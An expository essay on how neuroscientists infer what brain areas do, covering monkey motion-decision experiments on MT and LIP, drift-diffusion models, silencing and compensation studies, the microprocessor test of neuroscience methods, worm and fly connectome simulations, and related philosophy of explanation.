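A light touch changes the activity of hundreds of neurons in a sea slug, and a recording can't show which of them move the gill. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with monkeys. They have found neurons whose firing predicts which of two answers a monkey will give, but they can't tell from recordings alone whether the firing helps to produce the answer. Experiments show that it does in one brain area. In another area the firing predicts the answer much better, but researchers have argued for a decade about what it contributes.

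### The moving dots

The monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while dots flicker in a circle off to one side. On each trial some percentage of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the others reappear in random places. When the dots vanish, the monkey looks at one of two lights to report the direction, and it gets a drink if it is right. The monkey's threshold is the percentage of dots that must move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

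*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex. More than 90% of MT neurons respond mainly to movement in one direction, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. When the researchers destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT with a toxin, the monkey's threshold for judging motion rose three- to eightfold the next day, but only on the side of its visual field opposite the damage. It could still judge the tilt of stationary stripes there as well as before. With daily practice it recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost the whole of MT in one hemisphere, recovered only partly.

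The lesions show that MT matters for judging motion, but it might only supply a steady, non-specific drive to another area that holds the information about direction. Newsome and colleagues therefore recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an imaginary observer could judge direction from one neuron's firing alone. The observer compares the neuron with an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and picks the preferred direction of whichever fired more. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. With one neuron, the observer's threshold was 4.4%, lower than the monkey's 6.1%.

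The information was therefore available in MT, but the monkey might not have used it. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this by passing a weak current through an electrode in MT on half the trials, for as long as the dots were on the screen. The current excited mainly neurons that preferred one direction. It clearly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those it made them choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move that way, and in another, an extra 20.1%.

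The current probably did not just push the eyes towards one of the lights, because the effect largely disappeared when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't cover. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current biased the choices in opposite ways, which a non-specific drive would not do. So the stimulation is better evidence than the lesions that MT contributes a signal about direction.

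### Adding up noisy evidence

MT neurons respond to the dots' motion from moment to moment, but to judge weak motion well a monkey has to combine what it sees over time. In 1996 Shadlen and Newsome described neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal lobe, that might take part in this. Each of these neurons fires when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. If one of the answer lights is there, the firing climbs gradually on trials when the monkey is going to choose that light and falls when it is going to choose the other. The climb is steeper when the motion is stronger. If the monkey may answer as soon as it is ready, the firing reaches about the same level just before the eyes move, however strong the motion was.

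Psychologists already had a model with these features. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, a running total *x* starts at zero and changes a little in each short interval Δ*t*:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v*Δ*t* + *s*√Δ*t* × ε

The drift, *v*, is the average strength of the evidence. For the dots, its size is proportional to the percentage moving together, and its sign gives the direction. The last term is noise of size *s*, where ε is a new random number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at each step. The decision ends when *x* reaches one of two bounds, +*a* or −*a*. Taking longer helps because the drift accumulates in proportion to time, while the noise, which is independent from step to step, partly cancels and grows only with the square root of time.

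Suppose the drift is 1 per second, the noise is 1 and the bounds are at +1 and −1. With steps of a tenth of a second, the drift adds 0.1 each time and the noise is typically about 0.3 up or down. One run might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Noise | −0.35 | +0.12 | +0.41 | −0.08 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
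| Total *x* | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.27 |

The total passes the upper bound at 0.6 seconds, and the choice is correct. Another run with the same drift could reach the lower bound and produce an error. When the steps are very short, two formulas give the averages over many runs:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

| Drift per second | Correct | Mean decision time |
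|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

Weak evidence thus makes choices slower and less accurate. Moving the bounds out to 1.5 raises accuracy at a drift of 1 from 88% to 95% but lengthens the average decision to 1.36 seconds, so the bound also explains the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The model seemed to match the brain, with MT supplying the evidence, LIP holding the total, and the common level of LIP firing serving as the bound. In *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) built a computer model along these lines from simulated MT and LIP neurons. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) reported that stimulating MT made monkeys faster to choose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction and slower to choose the opposite one, as expected if the current adds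 to the drift.

The match with LIP was less certain. Researchers had found the smooth climb by averaging over many trials, and the average would look much the same if a neuron jumped from low to high firing at a different moment on each trial. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues reported that sudden jumps described many LIP neurons better than ramps did. In 2024 Natalie Steinemann and colleagues recorded large groups of LIP neurons together and found that on single trials their combined activity wandered towards a bound, much as the model requires. But *Functional dissection of signal and noise in MT and LIP during decision-making*, which recorded from both areas at once, found that LIP's fluctuations from trial to trial did not depend on MT's, although they should if LIP simply adds up MT's output.

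### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP and then silenced each area. They compared the neurons by choice probability. For two trials with identical displays but different answers, this is the chance that a neuron fired more on the trial that ended in the answer it favours. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70.

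Katz and colleagues silenced the neurons by injecting muscimol, a drug that stops cells from firing but does not affect passing fibres, at the places where they had found the best examples. Electrodes nearby confirmed that the cells had stopped firing. With MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%, and it returned to normal when the display moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced region did not cover. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, within the normal variation between sessions. The monkeys did not come to prefer either answer, and they gave the same weight as before to early and late parts of the display.

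The injections into LIP did affect behaviour. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered spots for a reward, they chose the spot on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often. So LIP contributed to where the monkeys looked, though apparently not to their judgement of motion.

There are several ways to explain why the neurons that predicted the choice best seemed to matter least. LIP might only receive a copy of a decision that other areas make. Other areas might take over when LIP fails. Or the signal might be redundant, with other areas doing the same work all along. These possibilities lead to different predictions, if one imagines being able to silence LIP together with the areas that could replace it:

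| | LIP silenced, first trials | LIP silenced, later trials | LIP and its replacements silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIP only reflects the decision | normal | normal | no worse than silencing the others alone |
| Other areas take over | impaired | recovers | impaired |
| The signal is redundant | normal | normal | impaired |

Katz and colleagues checked whether other brain areas were compensating for LIP. Performance didn't change within or across sessions. In 13 of the 21 sessions, they also tested the monkeys during the drug infusion and saw no early drop in performance. To test whether LIP in the other hemisphere was compensating, they ran six sessions with both answer lights on the affected side, and again found no clear effect. They concluded that LIP was not critical for these decisions, but left open the possibility that it contributes alongside other areas that can support the decisions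 without it.

### Later experiments on LIP

The 2016 experiments had put an answer light, rather than the moving display, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tried both arrangements in 2019 and found that silencing LIP impaired decisions mainly when the display was there. According to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, the 2016 study had examined LIP's part in planning a movement, whereas the new one suggested that LIP helps to evaluate what the monkey sees.

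Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found an effect even when the dots were on the unaffected side (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*). They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended in each of four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times the volume of cortex that earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of a pair of lights had come on first. Over the first hundred trials of the first session, all four chose the answer on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before.

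The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Two of these monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side when tested at the end of a session, so they had recovered only on the practised task. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that neurons can play a causal role in a behaviour without being necessary for it.

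These results count against the idea that LIP only reflects decisions, but they don't fully explain why the 2016 experiment found no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the conspicuous moving patches in that display let the monkeys decide without adding up much evidence. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the original display.

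Silencing MT made the monkeys less sensitive to motion, whereas silencing LIP mostly made them favour one side, much as if they had learned that this side was more often correct. The effects of silencing LIP on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. This pattern might arise because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere still had the evidence for both answers, but it would also arise if LIP adds a preference for one side to a total of the evidence kept in another area. So LIP can influence the choice, but it still isn't clear whether the evidence is added up there.

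### Silencing a part that isn't needed

A large effect of silencing a brain area can be as misleading as no effect. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied zebra finches, which learn a courtship song when young and repeat it almost unchanged as adults. A small brain area called Nif excites another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif on both sides with muscimol, the birds began singing within about twenty minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of a young bird. When the researchers destroyed Nif instead, the birds started singing two days later, and their song was much the same as before the operation.

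The birds had not relearned the song in the meantime, because they had not sung. To find out what had changed, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC in other birds while they destroyed Nif on one side. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing regained its old pattern over a similar period. In their computer model, HVC is a chain of groups of neurons, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reach their threshold and the chain stops early. If each neuron gradually becomes easier to excite when it fires too little, the chain starts working again. The model correctly predicted that the birds would at first sing more slowly and break off their songs early.

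Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex ruined the rats' performance. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of those rats, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before. They call a part like this "permissive" because the behaviour depends on its activity at the time, but the part supplies none of the information that shapes the behaviour. An "instructive" part supplies such information. MT is instructive by this standard, because stimulating different sites in it changes the monkey's answer in different directions.

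Permanent lesions don't always give the better answer, because the rest of the brain has time to reorganise afterwards, and a part that did essential work may then seem dispensable. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques, gives an example from the control of eye movements. A monkey that loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, has only temporary trouble moving its eyes, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

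### One hemisphere helps the other

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used brief silencing to find out how the parts of a system depend on one another. Their mice had to wait before licking left or right, and during the wait, neurons in the front of the motor cortex on both sides showed which way a mouse was going to lick. When the researchers used light to switch off this region on one side and then released it, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the coming lick. When they switched off both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended.

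The silenced hemisphere had therefore recovered the plan from the other one. Each hemisphere can also hold a plan by itself, since each still did so after the researchers cut the fibres that connect them. Normally, each can correct the other as well. Neither silencing one side nor recording from both would have been enough to show this.

Compensation can also develop slowly. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, mice with one side of the frontal cortex silenced were slow to move their eyes towards the opposite side. They recovered in about four days, even though the experimenters kept silencing the same area on test trials. Silencing the other side as well brought back the first day's impairment, which shows that the other side had taken over.

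### Decodable, used and organised

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who study artificial neural networks risk repeating mistakes that neuroscientists took decades to recognise. They distinguish several claims that a single experiment can seem to establish at once.

Information is decodable if an observer can read it from a system's activity, but the system may not use it. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of her visual system, but only some of those signals predict how she will classify it. Language models can also carry grammatical information that they don't need for the task they learned, and how accurately an observer can decode information is a poor guide to how much a model's answers depend on it. To test whether a system uses the information, researchers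 usually remove or alter it and see whether the output changes as expected.

Even when silencing a part changes behaviour, Hu and colleagues point out, the experiment has shown only that the part is causally relevant. It hasn't shown the part's causal role, which is the operation it performs. Silencing Nif ruins a finch's song, for example, but Nif doesn't store the song. Removing part of a language model is just as hard to interpret, because later parts sometimes make up for the loss, and by different amounts for different inputs. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform and then working out which quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same. One could, for example, disturb LIP briefly while the dots are moving. If LIP holds the running total, the disturbance should still affect a choice made much later, but if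 it passes on only the latest evidence, most of the effect should be gone by then.

A description of each part's role still leaves out how the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call organisation. Their example is the two hemispheres of the mouse brain. Both have the role of holding the plan, and researchers had to compare several kinds of silencing to find that each hemisphere could restore the other.

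Even with these distinctions, removal isn't a decisive test. In the LIP experiments, whether researchers found an effect depended on how much tissue they silenced and how soon afterwards they tested for one.

### A whole brain making a choice

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists in many countries, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain. Twelve laboratories had trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared, sometimes very faintly, on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre.

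Signals about the patch appeared first in visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity ramped up and also reflected the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. For long stretches of trials, the patch was more likely to appear on one side. A companion paper reported that the mouse's expectation about the side could be decoded from activity in 20–30% of brain areas, including some of the earliest in the visual pathway.

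The choice can be decoded from almost every area of the brain, but many of those areas may not help to make it. Much of the activity could be preparation for turning the wheel, or signals about the movement sent back from the areas that control it. In 2021, Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues tested mice on a similar task while silencing one spot after another across the top of the cortex. They found movement-related activity throughout, but silencing changed the mice's choices only at sites in the visual cortex and one frontal area. Other areas could have compensated for a silenced site and hidden its contribution, though the silencing was brief and unpredictable, which gave the brain little time to adapt.

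The small choice probability in monkeys' MT may similarly come partly from neurons that sway the choice and partly from signals that return to MT once the choice is forming. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) tries to separate these sources by measuring slow electrical signals in the visual cortex before and after silencing the cells there, and links the sources to different frequencies.

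### Populations in motion

Hu and colleagues say that even the choice of what to study, whether single neurons, circuits or the activity of whole populations, should be treated as a hypothesis. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the search for the area that decides has been looking at the wrong thing. On their view, one should describe the state of a population of neurons as a point, with one coordinate for each neuron's firing rate, and explain a decision by how that point moves:

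d**x**/d*t* = *F*(**x**, *u*)

Here **x** is the list of firing rates, *u* is the input, and *F* gives the direction and speed of change. This is the continuous form of the turnstile's rule for the next state. The drift-diffusion model is a simple case with one coordinate and added noise.

Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues gave the best-known example in 2013. Their monkeys saw dots that differed in both colour and movement, and a cue told them which to judge. Both features affected activity in the frontal cortex, whichever one the monkey was judging, so the irrelevant feature had not been blocked earlier in the brain. The researchers then trained an artificial network on the same task and examined how its state changed. The network had a row of stable states running from one answer to the other, and either kind of evidence pushed it off the row. It then settled back closer to an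 answer if the evidence was relevant, or roughly where it had started if the evidence was irrelevant. In such a network, the irrelevant feature can be decoded from its activity but has almost no effect on the choice, and no single unit selects the relevant feature.

The philosophers Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in 2008 that dynamical models of this general kind can explain behaviour without breaking the system into parts. Kaplan and Craver replied in 2011, using a model of people wagging their index fingers. If people start by alternating the fingers and then speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving together, and a short equation predicts the switch. They objected that the equation describes the switch very well but doesn't explain it, because its variables stand for the fingers' movements, not anything in the nervous system that produces them.

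This objection is weaker against Mante and Sussillo, whose coordinates are the firing rates of neurons. Mechanists can accept such an account, because their definition requires organised parts but doesn't require each part to have its own job. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the combination of parts and equations "dynamic mechanistic explanation", and they seem right that both approaches are needed here. The equation shows why a population returns to its path after a disturbance, but the experiments on mice were needed to establish that the correction came from the other hemisphere.

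Experiments can also identify the part of the brain that corresponds to a term in a model. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that when researchers silenced a small region of a monkey's superior colliculus, its choices towards the affected side became slower and less frequent. The drift-diffusion model fitted the change with a 31.9% higher bound for that side. So the colliculus seems to help detect when the total evidence is high enough, a step that earlier accounts had represented only as an abstract line on a graph.

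The dynamics can differ between animals that behave alike. Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of clicks, depending on a cue, and showed mathematically that networks could solve the problem in a range of ways. They reported in 2025 that all the rats performed well, but that their neural activity and the way they weighed the clicks over time suggested that different rats used different solutions.

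## A games chip and a fly brain: knowing every part

Neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's neurons, so when an explanation is incomplete, they can hope that more data would complete it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip for which they had all the data and already knew the right explanation.

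The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Their simulation calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation is too slow for anyone to play, so the simulated chip only started up each game.

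An engineer would describe the chip as a much more elaborate turnstile. It reads an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder switches other circuits on or off accordingly. If the instruction is to add, for example, the chip sends two numbers to the arithmetic unit and puts the sum in a register, a small store for one number. Then it reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead to anything like this account.

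### What the methods found

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that holds stored values | All the transistors are physically alike |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few transistors respond strongly to certain brightnesses | The five best examples have no direct part in setting the brightness |
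| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seem almost independent, but the whole group is strongly coordinated | The interactions behind this are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity (Granger causality) | Some true influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, where sums collect | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
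| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | True, but it hardly helps to explain how the chip computes |

Many of these results look like published findings about brains. The transistors that respond to brightness are a clear example of information that an observer can decode but the system does not use. Jonas and Kording suspect that these transistors just switch differently at different stages of the game.

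### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Breaking any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any of another 200 stopped two, and any of 186 stopped exactly one. Breaking any of the rest made no difference. A careless reader might conclude that some transistors are specifically for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

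But a game is a list of instructions, and the same circuits carry out the instructions of every game. Suppose Donkey Kong needs a certain instruction to start and the other two games don't. Breaking a transistor that helps decode this instruction would stop only Donkey Kong among the three games, but it would also stop a tax program that used the same instruction.

The lesion result is true of these three games, but testing a fourth could overturn it. It also doesn't show what operation the transistor performs. An engineer who knows the operation can predict which other programs will fail without it, including ones nobody has run.

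### Was it a fair test?

A chip is very unlike a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that brains are noisy, do far more at once and evolved, and that a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and no limits on access.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a method can depend on something that brains have and chips lack. Stimulating area MT shifted monkeys' choices towards the motion that the stimulated neurons prefer. This worked because neighbouring neurons there prefer similar motion, whereas neighbouring transistors may have nothing in common. Grace Lindsay argued in 2022 that artificial neural networks would be a better test of neuroscientists' tools, since they resemble brains more closely than chips do and researchers can still inspect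 every part.

Another objection is that better experiments would have revealed more. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists do try to isolate operations in this way, as in the experiments with moving dots. The study is therefore strongest as evidence against recording everything during natural behaviour and relying on algorithms to find the explanation.

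Better algorithms help somewhat. Xinyue Wang and Kording later trained a program on examples from the chip labelled with the correct causal connections, and it identified new connections more accurately than Granger causality did. But a list of which transistors affect which others does not show what they do together.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson from microprocessors in *Connectomes*, a review of brain wiring maps. They say nobody could work out how a microprocessor functions without a wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording would not disagree, because their whole simulation depended on such a diagram.

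### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording judged their results by a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

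The part of the 6502 that adds is a simple example. At the computational level, it finds the sum of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, it writes numbers in binary, using only 0 and 1, and works from right to left. In each column it combines two digits with the carry from the column before:

digit written = 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of the three are 1, otherwise 0

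For 5 + 3, the steps give 1000, which is binary for 8:

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit written | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the implementational level, a few transistors form each logic gate, a few gates form a one-column adder, and eight one-column adders form the whole adder.

The levels can vary separately. The 6502 also has a decimal mode, in which four binary digits stand for one decimal digit and the circuit carries when a digit passes nine. This mode solves the same problem on the same chip with a different representation and different steps. A machine made of levers instead of transistors could follow the binary steps.

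Marr thought that studying neurons alone could not explain vision, just as studying feathers alone could not explain how birds fly. Explaining Donkey Kong by a "Donkey Kong transistor" has the same problem, because it links a physical part directly to a game and leaves out the adding and decoding in between.

### A worm whose wiring is known

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a map of their connections, the first connectome. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a map predicts how signals spread. They used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording from the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a response reliable enough to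 pass a strict test. Many directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for having no response.

They compared these measurements with a simulation that set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and used gene activity to determine whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs, the simulation predicted responses less accurately than assuming that every pair had the average response.

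The researchers then had a computer choose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggested that signals were also travelling outside the wiring. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that the neuron has no synapse with. In mutant worms that can't release these normally, the wiring matched the measured signals somewhat better. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons in which the signal passed in normal worms but not in the mutants.

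The worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and the simulation included guesses about timing and other properties. But one of the clearest results doesn't depend on the simulation. A neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections, strongly activated several neurons that it reaches only through chains of two or three fragile connections.

### A fly's brain from its wiring

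Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with the fruit fly, whose brain map has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In their model the voltage *v* of every neuron follows the same equation:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

*V*rest is the resting voltage, −52 mV, and *T* is 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, the recent input, *g*, rises if that neuron's transmitter excites and falls if it inhibits. The change is 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two neurons, and it decays over about 5 milliseconds. When *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and returns to rest. A single impulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most firing needs many impulses close together.

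The model is far cruder than Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, because its neurons have no channels and fire according to a rule. It also leaves out neuropeptides, hunger and the shapes of cells, and its neurons don't fire until the experimenter stimulates some of them. Shiu and colleagues took every value from the map or from earlier research except the 0.275 mV, the model's one free parameter.

When the researchers stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The model also correctly predicted that all ten kinds of neuron already known to belong to this circuit would respond to sugar.

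The researchers then used light to activate 106 kinds of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 kinds would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 kinds it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the kinds, though answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions tested, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this set, which is probably the fairer figure.

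Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and they did, unless the sugar was very strong. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

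The model's failures mostly followed from its assumptions. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another failure involved a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides.

The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two short pathways from the senses to movement, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons they measured.

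### From 4,604 neurons to three

The 2024 map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues published the first map joining the two in an adult fly in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2025). They concluded from the wiring that sensory cells mainly influence motor neurons in their own part of the body, and that longer connections link these local loops.

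A headless fly can walk, so its nerve cord must be able to produce the rhythm of walking. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues looked for the source of that rhythm in a simulation of 4,604 neurons that control the front legs (*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, 2025). Nobody has measured the properties of most of these cells, so instead of training the simulation, they drew the values at random from plausible ranges and ran it many times. They switched on 933 neurons that carry excitatory signals down from the brain, one at a time, and only 37 produced a strong rhythm. One of these, DNg100, was already known to make flies walk.

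To find out which cells the rhythm needed, the researchers kept DNg100 active and silenced the others one by one, permanently removing a cell if the rhythm continued without it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained: two excitatory cells, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory cell, I1. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1. After a short delay, I1 shuts off both excitatory cells. I1 then falls silent for lack of input, and the cycle starts again.

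The full simulation led to two successful predictions about headless flies. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly made them step faster, and stimulating another type of neuron, whose function nobody knew, made their legs move rhythmically. Silencing E1 and E2 in a real fly would test the three-neuron circuit more directly, but Pugliese and colleagues did not yet have the genetic tools to do it.

The three-neuron circuit also reproduces less than the full simulation. Its rhythm stays the same when DNg100 is more active, and even the full simulation didn't coordinate the left and right legs. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that Salil Bidaye's team traced the wiring by a different route and proposed a circuit of five neurons, only one of which is in the three-neuron circuit.

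### Do the parts matter?

When Pugliese and colleagues silenced I1 in the full simulation, the rhythm continued because other inhibitory cells took over its role. In the map of a female fly, the search usually found a circuit with a different inhibitory cell and an extra excitatory one. In all these circuits, cells excite one another and then, after a delay, trigger their own inhibition. Biologists have built a genetic circuit that oscillates on a similar principle.

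Different parts can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam's 1975 example is a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that deducing this from the path of every atom, though possible in principle, would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. A good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.3 inches, is wider than the round hole. This explanation also applies to pegs made of other rigid materials, such as steel. Elliott Sober replied that the account of the atoms does explain what happens to this peg, even if few people want that much detail.

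Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that whole sciences work at Putnam's preferred level. Economists can make true generalisations about money although coins, banknotes and cheques have nothing physical in common that matters. In 1975 Robert Cummins described the method these sciences use, functional analysis, which explains a complicated ability by dividing it into simpler abilities that produce it when exercised in the right order. An assembly line's ability to make a car, for example, divides into the tasks done at each station. The steps for adding in binary are a functional analysis that doesn't mention transistors.

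Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver answered in 2011 that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. It can leave out the parts, but it is true only if the system has parts that do what it describes. Even Putnam's explanation depends on the peg's material, since a peg of warm butter would squeeze through the round hole. The chip is a harder case for anyone who thinks the parts don't matter. A machine could also add by looking up each sum in a stored table. Describing the 6502 this way would predict the same sums as the analysis with carries, but we can see from the circuit that the description is false.

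Daniel Weiskopf objected that the units in a good psychological model may not match any neat part of the brain. Mechanists can accept this, just as they can accept models of whole populations of neurons. Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that multiple realisability can be an illusion created by describing functions coarsely and parts finely. The fly circuits contain different named cells but share a pattern of excitation with delayed inhibition. Describing that pattern seems to explain better why there is a rhythm at all, but the description still has to be true of some cells in the fly.

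### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, which connects Shiu's brain model to a published model of a fly's body. A few neurons in the brain model influence speed, turning, grooming and feeding, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The team set by hand how strongly a neuron's firing affects movement. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but currently have little effect on the fly's behaviour.

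Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that one can conclude little from realistic walking. They used the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to control a virtual fly's body. They randomly connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically.

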